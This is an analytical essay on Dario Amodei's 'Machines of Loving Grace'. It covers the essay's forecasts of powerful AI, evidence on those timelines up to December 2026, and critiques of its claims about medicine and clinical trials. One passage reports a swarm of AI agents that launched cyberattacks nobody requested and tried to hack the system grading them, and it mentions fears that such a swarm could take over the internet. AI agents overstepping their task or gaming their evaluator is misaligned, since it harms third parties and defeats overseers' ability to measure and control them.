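# Dario Amodei's "Machines of Loving Grace": its predictions, its critics and the record to December 2026

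## What the essay claimed and which claims can be tested

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, published the essay *Machines of Loving Grace* in October 2024. It describes how the world might look some years after AI outperforms the best human experts, if "everything goes right". His central prediction is that such AI would bring 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine in 5 to 10 years. He also describes possible gains in mental health, the economies of poor countries and the strength of democracies, and ends by asking what people would do in an economy that might no longer need their labour.

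Before working on AI, Amodei earned a doctorate in biophysics from Princeton, with a thesis on measuring neural circuits, and studied cancer cells at Stanford's medical school. He recalled in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that he joined the field in 2014 because he had come to think AI would eventually be the most effective way to speed up biomedical research. He worked at Baidu, Google and OpenAI, and in 2021 he and six other former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. The medical parts of the 2024 essay draw on his professional experience, but he calls himself only "an informed amateur" in development economics.

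Before the essay, Anthropic had talked mostly about the dangers of AI, and Amodei gives his reasons. He argues that market forces will deliver many of the benefits anyway, whereas people's choices can change the risks. He also thinks that a company praising its own technology sounds like a propagandist. He dislikes AI leaders who talk like prophets, and he thinks that talk of uploaded minds and space travel makes readers take the subject less seriously. He still wrote the essay because some people had concluded that he was a "doomer", and because he thinks fear alone will not motivate anyone for long. The essay describes a good outcome, but Amodei does not claim that it is the likely one.

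### What counts as powerful AI

Amodei avoids the common term "artificial general intelligence", which he finds imprecise and loaded with hype. He writes of "powerful AI" instead, and gives it six properties:

- It is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, among them biology, programming, mathematics, engineering and writing. It can prove unsolved theorems, write extremely good novels and build difficult software from scratch.
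- It can use whatever a person working remotely can use, including text, audio, video, mouse, keyboard and the internet. It can order materials or direct an experiment, and it does so with more skill than the most capable humans.
- It can take on a task that lasts hours, days or weeks and finish it alone, asking for clarification where a good employee would.
- It has no body, but it can operate existing robots and laboratory equipment through a computer.
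- The computers that trained it can run millions of copies, each taking in information and acting roughly 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. (Amodei took this range from the models of 2024, which could read a page in a couple of seconds and write one in about twenty.)
- The copies can work on unrelated tasks or join forces on one, with some of them specialised for particular jobs.

Amodei summarizes this definition as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". He repeats the definition almost word for word in *The Adolescence of Technology*, the January 2026 sequel about risks. It is demanding, and a system that proves hard theorems but cannot manage a laboratory project for a week would not meet it.

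### Marginal returns to intelligence

To estimate how fast such a system would change things, Amodei borrows the idea of marginal returns from economics. An air force needs both planes and pilots, so once it has run out of planes, the marginal return to pilots is low and hiring more achieves little. Amodei proposes asking how much faster a task goes when more intelligence is available and everything else stays the same. If it goes only a little faster, something else is the limiting factor, and he lists five candidates.

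The first is the speed of the outside world. Cells and animals grow at their own pace, and many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones. The second is the need for data. Particle physicists have many clever theories but too few measurements to choose between them, and Amodei doubts that superintelligent physicists would do drastically better, except perhaps by getting a bigger accelerator built sooner. The third is intrinsic complexity. In a chaotic system such as three bodies orbiting one another, small errors grow exponentially, so even an enormous increase in computing power extends the forecast only slightly. The fourth is constraints from humans, such as the legal requirements on clinical trials. The last is physical laws that can't be broken, such as the rule that no signal travels faster than light.

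A little arithmetic shows why these factors matter so much. Suppose a research project spends a share *s* of its time waiting for things that no amount of thought can hurry, and AI makes the rest of the work *k* times faster. The whole project then runs faster by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{s + (1-s)/k}$$

which can never exceed 1/*s*. Computer engineers know this as Amdahl's law. A project that spends half its time waiting for cells and patients can at best double its speed, and a tenfold gain requires a waiting share below a tenth. Amodei does not use the formula, but he has an answer to it, which is that projects can run side by side. Ten times as many projects, each as slow as before, would still produce ten times as many discoveries a year, provided that most of them do not depend on one another and that someone supplies the laboratories. He thinks many important discoveries are independent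 in this way, and that ingenuity has mattered more to them than massive funding. The remaining dependence is why he predicts a century of progress in 5 to 10 years and is "very skeptical" of a century in one.

Amodei expects these factors to limit AI at first, but he expects AI to find ways around more of them over time. For example, it might develop a way to learn from cells in a dish what now requires live animals, or find ways to improve the clinical trial system.

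This reasoning leads Amodei to reject two opposing positions. The first is that superior intelligence would transform the world within seconds or days, with each AI building a better one until every technical problem is solved. He replies that experiments and hardware take too long for that, and that intelligence "isn't magic fairy dust". The second is that data and social habits already limit progress so much that better-than-human intelligence would add very little. Amodei credits the economist Tyler Cowen and the journalist Matt Yglesias with raising this as a serious concern, though he doubts that either fully holds it. He answers that he can think of hundreds of problems on which a large group of very able people would make rapid progress, especially if they could direct work in the real world.

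In a footnote, Amodei says he thinks AI will probably design better AI, but that this will matter less than one might imagine because the other factors would still limit the speed of progress. If AI far beyond human level could shorten experiments, progress would be faster than he forecasts.

### Five areas, unequal confidence

Amodei is most confident about biology and physical health. He predicts a "compressed 21st century," in which all of the century's medical progress happens within a few years of powerful AI. He applies the same reasoning to neuroscience and mental health, and guesses that most mental illness could become curable or preventable in the same period.

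He is less sure about economic development. Economies involve people, institutions and corruption as well as technology, so extra intelligence may help less there. He is optimistic about getting new treatments to poor countries and "hopeful, though not confident" about unprecedented growth. He is least confident about peace and governance. He writes that AI can help autocrats as readily as democrats, and he sees "no strong reason" to expect it to favour democracy inherently. He mainly offers a plan, the "entente strategy", in which a coalition of democracies would gain a lead in powerful AI and share its benefits with countries that join. He leaves questions about work and meaning largely open. He believes people can find meaning in activities that machines do better, but he has no settled view of how an economy would support people whose labour had lost its value. He says the section is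 short because clear answers are lacking.

### When the predictions fall due

The 5 to 10 years start when powerful AI arrives, so a later arrival moves both ends of the window. Amodei counts from the day of writing only once, when he invites readers to imagine his list of medical advances achieved "7-12 years from now", which he says would fit "an aggressive AI timeline". From October 2024, that means late 2031 to late 2036, and it implies powerful AI by about the end of 2026.

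| Powerful AI arrives | Five years later | Ten years later |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2026 (the aggressive case) | Late 2031 | Late 2036 |
| Early 2027 | Early 2032 | Early 2037 |
| 2030 | 2035 | 2040 |

Amodei's later wording is less careful about when the 5–10 years begin. In September 2026 he wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI could cure most major diseases "in the next 5–10 years", which again gives 2031 to 2036. But earlier that year, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he had put powerful AI a further "year or two" of steady progress away, and counting from its arrival gives roughly 2032 to 2038. The gap is small, but it would become a problem if he were still writing "the next 5–10 years" in 2030.

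Some of the claims can already be tested. The clearest is the arrival date, although Amodei worded it loosely in 2024, writing that powerful AI "could come as early as 2026" but might take much longer. If 2026 ends without it, that sentence will still be true, but the aggressive timeline will have failed. Amodei is firmer in the sequel, where he sees "a very strong chance" of arrival within the next few years. Observers can also test each property in the definition of powerful AI separately. Proving open theorems, working alone for days and running laboratory equipment are different skills, and progress on any of them is an early sign.

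Amodei's assumptions about bottlenecks can also be tested before powerful AI exists. He holds that about one major discovery a year drives more than half of the progress in biology, that scientists could often have made these discoveries years earlier, and that drugs which work very well get through trials quickly. These claims are about the past and present, so historians of science or anyone with approval data can check them. He has since shifted his emphasis on the third claim. In 2024 he expected a delay of about a year from end to end for a drug that works really well. He later said that drugs typically take 7 to 8 years to get through the American and European regulators, and warned that without reform a flood of AI-designed drugs would "jam or overload" the system.

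The essay's large predictions (the compressed century, the end of most mental illness and the spread of treatments to the poorest countries) are not yet due. A few will be hard to score even in 2040. Amodei concedes that researchers might double the human lifespan within the predicted period but be unable to know it yet. He calls 20% annual growth in developing countries "a dream scenario", so missing that figure would not refute his predictions.

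### Two general objections

A critic could object that these conditions make the forecast impossible to disprove. If people still die of the same diseases in 2037, a defender could answer that AI never met Amodei's definition, that something went wrong along the way, or that governments and companies did not make the effort he called for.

Amodei grants part of this. He calls the essay's contents guesses, expects most of the details to be wrong, and offers the text as a "starting prompt" for specialists who could write a better one. He prefers a concrete vision to a heavily hedged one because he thinks it does more to advance discussion. He also specifies what has to arrive before his timelines begin, which many AI forecasters do not.

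The complaint is too strong for medicine, because a conditional forecast fails if the condition holds and the result does not follow. Amodei says cancer death rates have been falling about 2% a year, and ten more years at that pace would lower them by about 18%. He thinks reductions of 95% or more are possible. If AI meets the definition in 2027, no catastrophe intervenes, and cancer death rates in 2037 are still on the old trend line, he was wrong about what intelligence can do for medicine. The complaint has more force in governance, where "everything goes right" is close to being the prediction itself.

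The start date is probably the main weakness, because people would have to agree on it before they could judge whether the predictions came true.

Amodei gives no test for when an AI system meets his definition of powerful AI, and systems do not acquire its six properties all at once. Two fair-minded observers could therefore disagree by years about when powerful AI arrived, and so about the deadline for his predictions.

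The other objection is about motive, since Amodei profits if readers believe him. When the essay appeared, the news site Quartz reported that Anthropic was trying to raise billions of dollars, and remarked drily that its AI was ready to solve the world's problems if the money came in. Sherwood News put the company's reported valuation at about $15 billion, which a new funding round was meant to double. After it went public in November 2026, Anthropic was worth more than $1.5 trillion, about a hundred times its reported valuation when the essay appeared.

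Amodei anticipated this criticism. He writes that it is "bad for your soul" to spend too much time "talking your book", a traders' phrase for praising what one already owns, and he said that Anthropic would go on talking mainly about risks. He has largely kept to that, publishing a long essay on the dangers in January 2026 and calling in September for slower progress in AI capabilities. But he still has the incentive he acknowledged, and warnings can also serve a company, because saying that a technology might upend the world can make it more attractive to buyers. Amodei acknowledges that people have accused Anthropic of hype for talking about risk.

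Amodei's stake matters more for some claims than for others. Readers can check how long drug trials take or how fast East Asian economies once grew without relying on him, but he presents the tenfold speed-up in biology as a guess and bases it partly on his general experience as a biologist. However, he lowers his confidence from one area to the next, which someone writing purely to sell would have had little reason to do, and Sherwood News noticed "plenty of hedging". Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), complains that Amodei keeps opening his essays with AI's great potential and asserts it more than he argues for it. That is fair to the short openings of 2026 but less fair to the 2024 essay, which argues at length about biology, though less fully about governance.

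Amodei's date for the arrival of powerful AI is the claim in which his inside knowledge is hardest to separate from his financial interest. He bases the date partly on what he has seen at Anthropic, most of which outsiders cannot inspect, and an early date helps to justify what investors pay for the company.

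## When powerful AI would arrive: Anthropic's forecasts and the evidence

In *Machines of Loving Grace*, published in October 2024, Amodei wrote only one sentence about when powerful AI would arrive, saying it could come in 2026 or much later. He was firmer three months later, when the Chinese company DeepSeek had just released models that came close to American ones at lower cost. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, he argued that these releases did not change the timeline, and that AI "smarter than almost all humans at almost all things" was still "most likely to happen in 2026-2027".

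Anthropic's boldest wording came in March 2025, in the public announcement of its advice to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy on a national AI plan. The company wrote "we expect powerful AI systems will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027" and credited this to *Machines of Loving Grace*, but the essay contains no such statement. In the submission itself, Anthropic (2025) wrote only that such systems "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027", although it also said that powerful AI would arrive within the current presidential term, which ends in January 2029.

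In January 2026, Amodei wrote in his essay on AI's risks that powerful AI could be "as little as 1–2 years away", though possibly much further, and again credited the 2024 essay. He saw a "decent chance" that it would arrive within one to two years, which means 2027 or 2028. The same range counted from October 2024 would have meant late 2025 to late 2026. By June, he called powerful AI likely if the scaling laws (the finding that models improve predictably as developers add computing power) held for another year or two, which would put its arrival between mid-2027 and mid-2028.

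Amodei became more confident that powerful AI was coming while also expecting it later, which is not a contradiction. But when he wrote about DeepSeek, the middle of his range was the start of 2027, and seventeen months later it was the end of 2027, so the expected wait had shrunk by only about six months.

### Greenblatt's test

In November 2025 Ryan Greenblatt, of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, proposed a test that Anthropic's forecast could clearly fail. In *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* he reads Amodei's definition as implying that powerful AI could automate three kinds of work with almost no human help: AI research and development, the remote part of scientific research at any given company in most relevant fields, and the vast majority of white-collar work that people can do remotely. The forecast fails if AI obviously cannot do any of the three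 by the start of July 2027. This test is generous to Anthropic, because success at any one of them would be enough to avoid failure. Greenblatt still gave powerful AI by early 2027 only about a 6% chance.

Greenblatt argued mainly from a trend. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures their time horizon, the length of task (in skilled human time) that a model completes at a given success rate. Extending METR's trend line gave 16 hours at 50% success by the end of 2026, and only 3 hours at 80%. Greenblatt halved METR's figures to estimate how models would do on real engineering work inside an AI company, which is messier than test tasks. That left about one working day at 50% success, far short of what a model would need to replace research engineers. He expected a further delay, possibly of one to four years, because AI tends to need more than a year to go from beating competent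 professionals to beating the best, and because the last few awkward skills may be the hardest to train.

Progress was faster than the trend predicted. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) cites METR's finding that Claude Mythos Preview, a model from spring 2026, could work for at least 16 hours, near the limit of what METR's tasks could measure. The model reached Greenblatt's figure for December about eight months early, and the doubling time had fallen from seven months to roughly four. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* puts the model's horizon at 87 hours, but that figure is rough because it was converted from a broader capability index. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

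Greenblatt also worked backwards from powerful AI in March 2027 to the milestones Anthropic should have expected along the way. He did this by compressing the timeline of *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of very fast AI progress, to about 60% of its length. The milestones are therefore his reconstruction, and Anthropic never endorsed them. A 5x speed-up means AI helps as much as if every research engineer did all their work, including meetings, five times as fast. The results below come from Anthropic and from a METR inspection of the company, which Chan and Huamani (2026) reported for the Associated Press on 5 November in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

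| Date | Milestone for Anthropic's view | Nearest evidence |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Engineers sped up 1.8x; AI completes most day-long tasks | Mythos Preview reaches at least 16 hours on METR's tests, or 8 after halving |
| June 2026 | Almost 3x; most two-week tasks | Research staff estimate 4x output with Mythos Preview, which Anthropic thinks is too high |
| September 2026 | 5x; most tasks that take many months | METR estimates that Anthropic's models improve about twice as fast as a year before |
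| December 2026 | AI fully automates research engineering | In METR's latest findings, AI cannot yet do the most important parts of model training on its own |

Through the spring, events stayed surprisingly close to this timeline. On the forum LessWrong, wunan relayed an argument that progress would have been ahead of it if Anthropic's figures for an earlier model, Opus 4.6, were taken at face value, since heavy users reported a median speed-up of 2x. The argument included the caveat that those figures were probably inflated, and a commenter rejected them outright, citing a METR experiment in which people overestimated how much AI helped them. That doubt applies to the 4x figure too. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* describes a survey of 18 researchers in which only one thought Mythos Preview could already replace an entry-level research scientist.

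The December milestone does not appear to have been met. Greenblatt had said in advance that if AI was speeding engineers up threefold and usually finishing multi-week tasks by June, he would raise his 6% estimate to perhaps 15%, and put the chance at 50% only by the start of 2031. The evidence for June was weaker than that, especially on task length, so by his rule the chance should be between 6% and 15%.

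Greenblatt guessed that engineers working ten times as fast would make AI progress only about 70% faster. That is hard to reconcile with METR's view that Anthropic's pace of progress has roughly doubled and that AI is much of the reason, since nothing Anthropic has published suggests a tenfold speed-up of its engineers. Perhaps AI now helps with research as well as engineering, or perhaps METR's measure overstates Anthropic's progress.

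### Ninety per cent of the code

Amodei had offered almost no milestones, so Greenblatt had to reconstruct them. The exception came in March 2025, when Amodei said at the Council on Foreign Relations that AI would be writing 90% of code in three to six months and might be "writing essentially all of the code" in twelve.

Amodei missed his first deadline, September 2025, for AI to be writing 90% of code. Greenblatt judged in November 2025 that AI had not reached that share, though it probably wrote the majority of code at Anthropic. Anthropic later reported that Claude had written more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026. Even at a company that builds coding models, the published figure was still below 90% fourteen months after the forecast. On the same evidence, his forecast for March 2026, which he had qualified with "may", was also too early. He was right about the direction,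 since Claude's share at Anthropic had been in the low single digits before February 2025.

Even if the forecast had come true, it would have been weak evidence of AI's usefulness, because the share of code that AI writes has no fixed relation to how much faster engineers work. If typing code filled a third of an engineer's week and AI did all of it instantly, AI's share would be 100%, but the engineer would work only 1.5 times as fast. Greenblatt points out that Anthropic's staff put their own speed-up at 20–40% when AI was already writing much of their code. AI also writes code that no one would otherwise have bothered to write. In April 2026 Claude made over 800 fixes to one class of errors, a job that the supervising engineer thought would have taken a person four years. Anthropic counts eight times as many lines merged per engineer per day as in 2024, and calls that figure "almost certainly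 an overstatement" of the gain in productivity.

In a footnote in January 2026, Amodei called writing all the code and doing a software engineer's whole job "very different things", since engineers also test, deploy and revise what they build. Yet at Davos that same month, as Fortune (2026) reported, he repeated his prediction that AI would replace the work of software engineers within a year. That would be harder than writing all the code, and the deadline is January 2027.

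### The definition against December 2026

Amodei's definition of powerful AI includes the ability to prove unsolved theorems, and that skill has improved quickly. In January 2026 he wrote that models were beginning to make progress on unsolved mathematical problems, three years after they struggled with elementary school arithmetic. He also wrote that some of the strongest engineers he had met were handing over almost all their coding to AI.

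But the definition requires exceptional ability in most relevant fields, and the best evidence comes from programming. Amodei notes that Claude Opus 4.5 scored higher on one of Anthropic's engineering interviews than any candidate in the company's history. By May 2026 Claude succeeded at 76% of the most open-ended coding tasks that Anthropic tracks, up 50 percentage points in six months, though another copy of Claude judged the results. That success rate doesn't show that Claude is better than the best engineers, who might have completed more of the same tasks. Results from software also can't show whether AI writes extremely good novels or directs a biology experiment better than a leading biologist.

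Amodei also requires AI to use a computer, including its video and audio, better than the most capable humans. Models make more basic mistakes here. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly and colleagues, November 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy. The five best models got 96–98% right on a single try but averaged 86% when they had to be right consistently, across repeated tries and slight variations. Nearly three quarters of the wrong answers came from misreading images. Amodei's requirement for physical equipment is milder, since the AI only has to control it. *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (Artificial Analysis, November 2026) found that the best model succeeded in 61 of 100 simulated attempts.

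Greenblatt notes that working alone for "hours, days, or weeks" could refer to the time a person would need or the time the AI spends. If it means the time a person would need, AI can do tasks that take days, at least in software. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* reports that Mythos Preview completed two of three AI research tasks that would take a person more than 40 hours. Three tasks are too few to establish that AI can reliably do tasks that would take a person weeks.

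Running millions of copies of a model at once mainly requires computing power, and Amodei notes that projected clusters would be large enough by about 2027. Copies can already cooperate. In one alarming incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face, a swarm of agents carried out cyberattacks that nobody had asked for and tried to hack the system grading them. Amodei wrote that individual agents sacrificed themselves for the group's success.

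These results fall short of the definition, so powerful AI does not seem to have arrived by early December 2026. A system that met the definition should be able to train its successor without help, and METR found in the autumn that AI could not yet do so. On the most aggressive reading of the 2024 essay, powerful AI had less than four weeks left to arrive. Anthropic's forecast of "late 2026 or early 2027" could still come true, but only with very fast progress on the work that still depended on people.

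Greenblatt doubted Anthropic's date more than he doubted that powerful AI would arrive. In November 2025 he thought that AI at least that capable was plausible within five years and more likely than not within ten. He expected that in December 2026 AI would be speeding up engineers by about 1.75x and typically finishing tasks nearly a day long, and he planned to move his estimate slightly later if that happened. Task lengths on METR's tests have since grown faster than he expected. But even if progress in 2026 was fast, he forecast a 50% chance of such AI by the start of 2031, well after the mid-2027 to mid-2028 that Amodei's June wording implies.

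OpenAI's target was closer to Amodei's. In late 2025 it announced a goal of automating AI research by March 2028, though Jakub Pachocki, speaking for OpenAI, warned that the company might be quite wrong about the dates. Automated AI research is also only part of what Amodei's definition requires. Greenblatt knew of nobody at Anthropic except Amodei and Jack Clark who expected powerful AI by early 2027, though he thought many people there expected it only somewhat later.

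### AI that builds AI, and the call to slow down

Much of the disagreement is about whether AI will soon speed up its own development. In 2024 Amodei discussed this only in a footnote, where he expected AI-built AI to matter less than people might imagine. By January 2026 he thought one generation of AI might build the next without human help in one to two years. Anthropic's February risk report had a section on the dangers of automated research, which METR (2026) reviewed in May. In June Amodei proposed compulsory testing for such research. By September he was writing that AI had been "advancing drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build AI.

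This is a real change of view, but it contradicts only part of the old one. The footnote was about science outside AI, where slow experiments would hold back even a very intelligent system, and that may still be true. His estimate of the dangers has changed. A cyberattack happens almost entirely inside computers, so slow experiments do little to hold it back.

Anthropic's evidence suggests that AI has automated carrying out research much more than deciding what to research. The company regularly asks its models to make the training code for a small AI model run faster. Claude Opus 4 sped it up about 3x in May 2025, and Mythos Preview about 52x in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to reach 4x. In another experiment, agents worked on how a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. They closed 97% of the gap between the worst and best possible results, compared with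 23% for two researchers in about a week. Anthropic adds that humans had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and that the method did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

Judgement is harder to measure. Anthropic picked 129 moments when its researchers had made a mistake and asked models what they would have done next. Another copy of Claude, which knew how each session ended, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion 64% of the time, up from 51% for the best model of November 2025. Because the test includes only human mistakes, it cannot show that Claude has better judgement than a researcher. The improvement over five months is more informative than the score itself, and Anthropic still sees large gaps in how Claude chooses goals.

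On 12 September 2026 Amodei called on AI companies to slow down how fast they improve their models. He had thought a pause made little sense in 2023, because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about controlling dangerous ones. He now argued that "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a swarm like the one in the Hugging Face incident might be able to take over the whole internet. Anthropic immediately committed to giving outside evaluators employee-like access. Under his proposal, companies in democracies would agree to limit the speed of progress, and governments, including authoritarian ones, would later do the same.

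For METR's November report, Anthropic provided about 11 weeks of internal data, from mid-August to late October, and let METR interview staff. METR concluded that Anthropic had made as much progress on benchmarks in the past year as in the two years before October 2025. It confidently ruled out growth in computing power as the cause and guessed that the cause was AI itself. It also found that Anthropic's public risk report of August had understated the acceleration. METR's team had some disagreements, and METR warned that the doubled pace might apply only to well-specified tasks that a computer can grade. Anthropic did not immediately comment, Chan and Huamani report.

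The finding is awkward for Amodei, but it does not show that he broke a promise, since he had not said Anthropic would slow down alone. Most of the year METR measured also came before his call, and the data stop about six weeks after it. The call makes his forecast harder to judge, because if companies and governments adopted his plan, powerful AI might arrive later than he forecast because they chose to delay it.

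## Whether more intelligence would speed up cures

For the 5 to 10 years after powerful AI arrives, Amodei expects roughly the following advances in medicine and mental health:

- Doctors can prevent or treat nearly all natural infectious diseases, though fast-evolving hospital bacteria may hold out.
- Cancer deaths and new cases both fall by 95% or more, with some rare cancers persisting.
- Embryo screening and gene editing prevent or cure most genetic disease.
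- Alzheimer's becomes preventable, perhaps by simple means, although existing damage may be hard to reverse.
- The human lifespan doubles to about 150 years.
- Most mental illness becomes curable or very treatable, including depression, schizophrenia, addiction and PTSD. Conditions rooted in the brain's structure, such as psychopathy, may be harder.

Amodei says he used no rigorous method for his list of predictions. He gets a lifespan of 150 years by extending a trend, the rise in life expectancy from about 40 to 75 in the twentieth century. He acknowledges that most of that gain came from preventing early deaths, mainly of children. Reaching 150, however, would mean slowing ageing. His best evidence that this is possible is that some drugs lengthen the maximum lifespan of rats by 25–50%.

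Amodei gives less evidence for his psychiatric prediction than for his cancer prediction. For cancer he can point to falling death rates, but he offers no such trend for depression or schizophrenia, and he says he is not an expert in psychiatric disease. He expects progress from new drugs and genetics, tools that measure and control individual neurons, computer models of the brain, and better behavioural therapy, including an "AI coach". He guesses that human researchers would cure or prevent most mental illness within a century without AI, and that AI would make this happen sooner.

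### The tenfold argument

Amodei's case for a tenfold speed-up has four premises:

1. About one major discovery a year, usually a new tool or technique such as gene editing, drives more than half of the progress in biology.
2. A few people make these discoveries, often the same people repeatedly, with little money and years later than they could have. This suggests that talent is what is scarce.
3. Most of the discoveries do not depend on one another, so scientists could pursue many at once.
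4. Everything else in biology and medicine mostly follows from them.

The argument needs the fourth premise. Suppose major discoveries account for half of progress and AI makes them ten times as frequent, while the other half continues at its old pace. Total progress would then be only 5.5 times as fast, and 5 to 10 years would yield roughly 27 to 55 years' worth. For the full century of progress, AI would also have to speed up the routine work that turns a discovery into a treatment.

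The second premise is weakened by hindsight, because Amodei picked his examples from successes and so left out cheap, neglected projects that failed. When the same people succeed repeatedly, the cause may be skill, but it may also be the money and equipment that their first success brought them. A fairer test would be to take everything biologists thought promising in, say, 1990 and find out why each idea worked or stalled.

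His main example also supports his case less clearly than he suggests. He says biologists had known about CRISPR, a bacterial defence against viruses, since the 1980s and took another 25 years to see that it could edit genes. But in 1987 researchers had found only an unexplained pattern of repeated DNA. Biologists did not notice until 2005 that the stretches between the repeats matched DNA from viruses, and they needed databases of sequenced genomes to see it. Much of the 25-year delay was therefore due to a lack of data. Smarter scientists could more plausibly have shortened the seven years from 2005 to 2012. Amodei's other example, the mRNA vaccine, came late partly because other scientists would not support the work, an institutional failure that more good ideas would not necessarily have fixed.

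Niko McCarty's *Levers for Biological Progress*, a friendly reply from November 2024, argues that slow experiments are probably the greatest bottleneck in biology. Almost all experiments in molecular biology require copying a piece of DNA and inserting it into cells, which can take a week. Human cells divide only about once a day. Troubleshooting is also slow, and one London laboratory spent six months discovering that a chemical from a rubber gasket was ruining its experiment. The other problem McCarty discusses is scarce data. Even in *E. coli*, the most studied microbe, hundreds of genes have unknown functions, and biologists often have to insert a plant gene to find out whether it will work there.

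Amodei agrees that these limits exist, but says critics wrongly picture AI as software for analysing data. He means a "virtual biologist" that designs experiments, directs people or robots to carry them out, and invents better ways to measure. This is a good answer to the complaint that AI cannot produce data. It also fits McCarty's proposals, such as cheaper DNA and faster-growing microbes, which McCarty thinks people could develop without AI but would probably develop sooner with it. But if AI needs better tools before it can predict what cells do, building them may take up the early years of the window.

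In 2026 the AI news site Transformer raised a harder problem, that of turning a discovery into a treatment. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, succeeded because biologists had already collected a large, clean set of known shapes and could check its predictions. Nothing comparable exists for cancer, which is more than 200 diseases. Researchers usually have to destroy a cell to measure what is in it, so they cannot watch the same tumour cell evolve. They can watch cells grown in a dish over time, but those cells lack the surrounding organs and immune system that affect how cancer spreads in the body.

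Running projects side by side does not solve this. A thousand laboratories can test a thousand ideas in a month, but none can learn in that time whether a treatment prevents relapse for five years. The tenfold claim is therefore most believable for tools and molecules, and least believable for diseases that progress slowly, such as Alzheimer's. In the Future of Life Institute's *What AI Companies Get Wrong About Curing Cancer*, the physician-scientist Emilia Javorsky also names poor incentives as an obstacle.

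### The cancer trend

Amodei takes the 2% yearly fall in cancer death rates to mean that human science is "on track to eliminate most cancer" this century. If the fall continues at that pace, the death rate after *t* years will be today's rate multiplied by 0.98 to the power *t*.

| Years at 2% a year | Share of today's death rate remaining |
|---|---|
| 50 | 36% |
| 76 (2024 to 2100) | 22% |
| 100 | 13% |
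| 148 | 5% |

"Most" is fair, since the trend would remove about 78% of the death rate by 2100. But at that pace, the 95% cut he thinks possible would take about 148 years. Achieving it in 5 to 10 years would require progress 15 to 30 times as fast, well beyond the tenfold speed-up he argues for. Death rates would have to fall by 26% a year for ten years, or by 45% a year for five.

The 2% figure may also be too high. American cancer death rates have fallen by about a third since the early 1990s, an average of 1.2% to 1.3% a year. At that pace, a 95% cut would take well over 200 years. Some of the fall came from people giving up smoking, a gain that better drugs cannot repeat. Amodei also predicts 95% fewer new cases, but he gives no trend for those.

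None of this rules out a sudden breakthrough, such as the drugs Amodei hopes will stop tumours at a very early stage. But a breakthrough would depart from the trend, so the trend is not evidence that one will happen.

### Why clinical trials are slow

Amodei thinks trials are slow in large part because most drugs are weak. The average cancer drug extends survival by a few months and has serious side effects, so researchers need huge studies to tell whether the drug is worth taking. He argues that approval is much quicker when a drug works very well. Regulators approved the mRNA vaccines for COVID in nine months, and he thinks two would have been enough. He repeated his one-year estimate in a later interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel.

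In *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials*, Ruxandra Teslo, a geneticist who co-founded a project to make trials easier to run, replies that Amodei has confused a trial's chance of success with how long it takes. About 10% of drugs that enter human testing succeed. Better drugs improve those odds but do little to shorten trials, because someone still has to recruit patients, satisfy regulators and wait for the results. Teslo thinks a lack of intelligence is rarely the biggest barrier.

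A standard rule for sample sizes shows how much each of them gets right. The effect size *d* is the average benefit of a treatment divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much patients naturally vary. To have an 80% chance of detecting the benefit at the usual 5% significance level, a trial needs roughly this many patients in each arm:

$$n \approx \frac{16}{d^2}$$

A weak drug with an effect size of 0.2 needs 400 patients per arm, while a strong one with an effect size of 0.8 needs only 25. This is Amodei's point, and it is a large saving. But the number of patients affects only part of the schedule. Imagine a two-arm trial that takes six months to set up, recruits 20 patients a month and follows each of them for a year:

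| | Effect size 0.2 | Effect size 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Patients in both arms | 800 | 50 |
| Set-up | 6 months | 6 months |
| Recruitment | 40 months | 2.5 months |
| Follow-up of the last patient | 12 months | 12 months |
| Total | 58 months | 20.5 months |

The stronger drug needs one-sixteenth as many patients, but its trial is only 2.8 times as fast. That speedup also applies to just one trial, and a new drug normally goes through three phases of trials.

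Safety testing requires many patients, however well a drug works. To have a 95% chance of seeing even one case of a side effect that affects one patient in 1,000, researchers have to treat about 3,000 people. Pfizer and Moderna also needed large trials for their COVID vaccines, with at least 30,000 volunteers each, because only a small fraction would catch the virus during the trial. The trials were quick because infections were spreading fast, and governments had paid for factories before the results were in. Those conditions are rare. Most companies wait for good results before they build large-scale production, and scaling up a drug made by living cells is slow.

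Osteoporosis is Teslo's best counterexample. Researchers have an unusually good animal model for it, a rat with its ovaries removed, and nearly 84% of final-stage trials succeed, compared with about 58% across all diseases. The high success rate hasn't been enough to attract many companies, and only two drugs remain in late-stage development. Trials have to show that patients break fewer bones, which takes 10,000 to 16,000 people, three to five years and $500 million to $1 billion. A more effective drug would need a smaller trial, but even if it prevented every fracture, researchers would have to wait until enough people in the comparison group had broken a bone.

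Teslo also argues that slow trials affect which diseases companies work on. A 2015 study of cancer research found that blood cancers, for which regulators usually accept early signs of benefit, attracted 112% more private investment than solid tumours. If AI produces many good drug candidates and trials stay slow, companies will probably favour diseases whose trials give quick results, and treatments for ageing will fall further behind.

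### Amodei's proposals for drug approval

By June 2026, Amodei had made regulation central to his case. *Policy on the AI Exponential* follows its warning about 7-to-8-year approvals with proposals for reform. Amodei still expected treatments with larger effects to need smaller, cheaper trials, but he asked regulators to decide now what evidence they would need before accepting AI methods in place of slower ones. These methods would predict toxicity without tests on several animal species, choose doses more accurately, and simulate some of the untreated patients in a trial. He also wanted more surrogate endpoints, which are early measurements that reliably predict whether patients will benefit.

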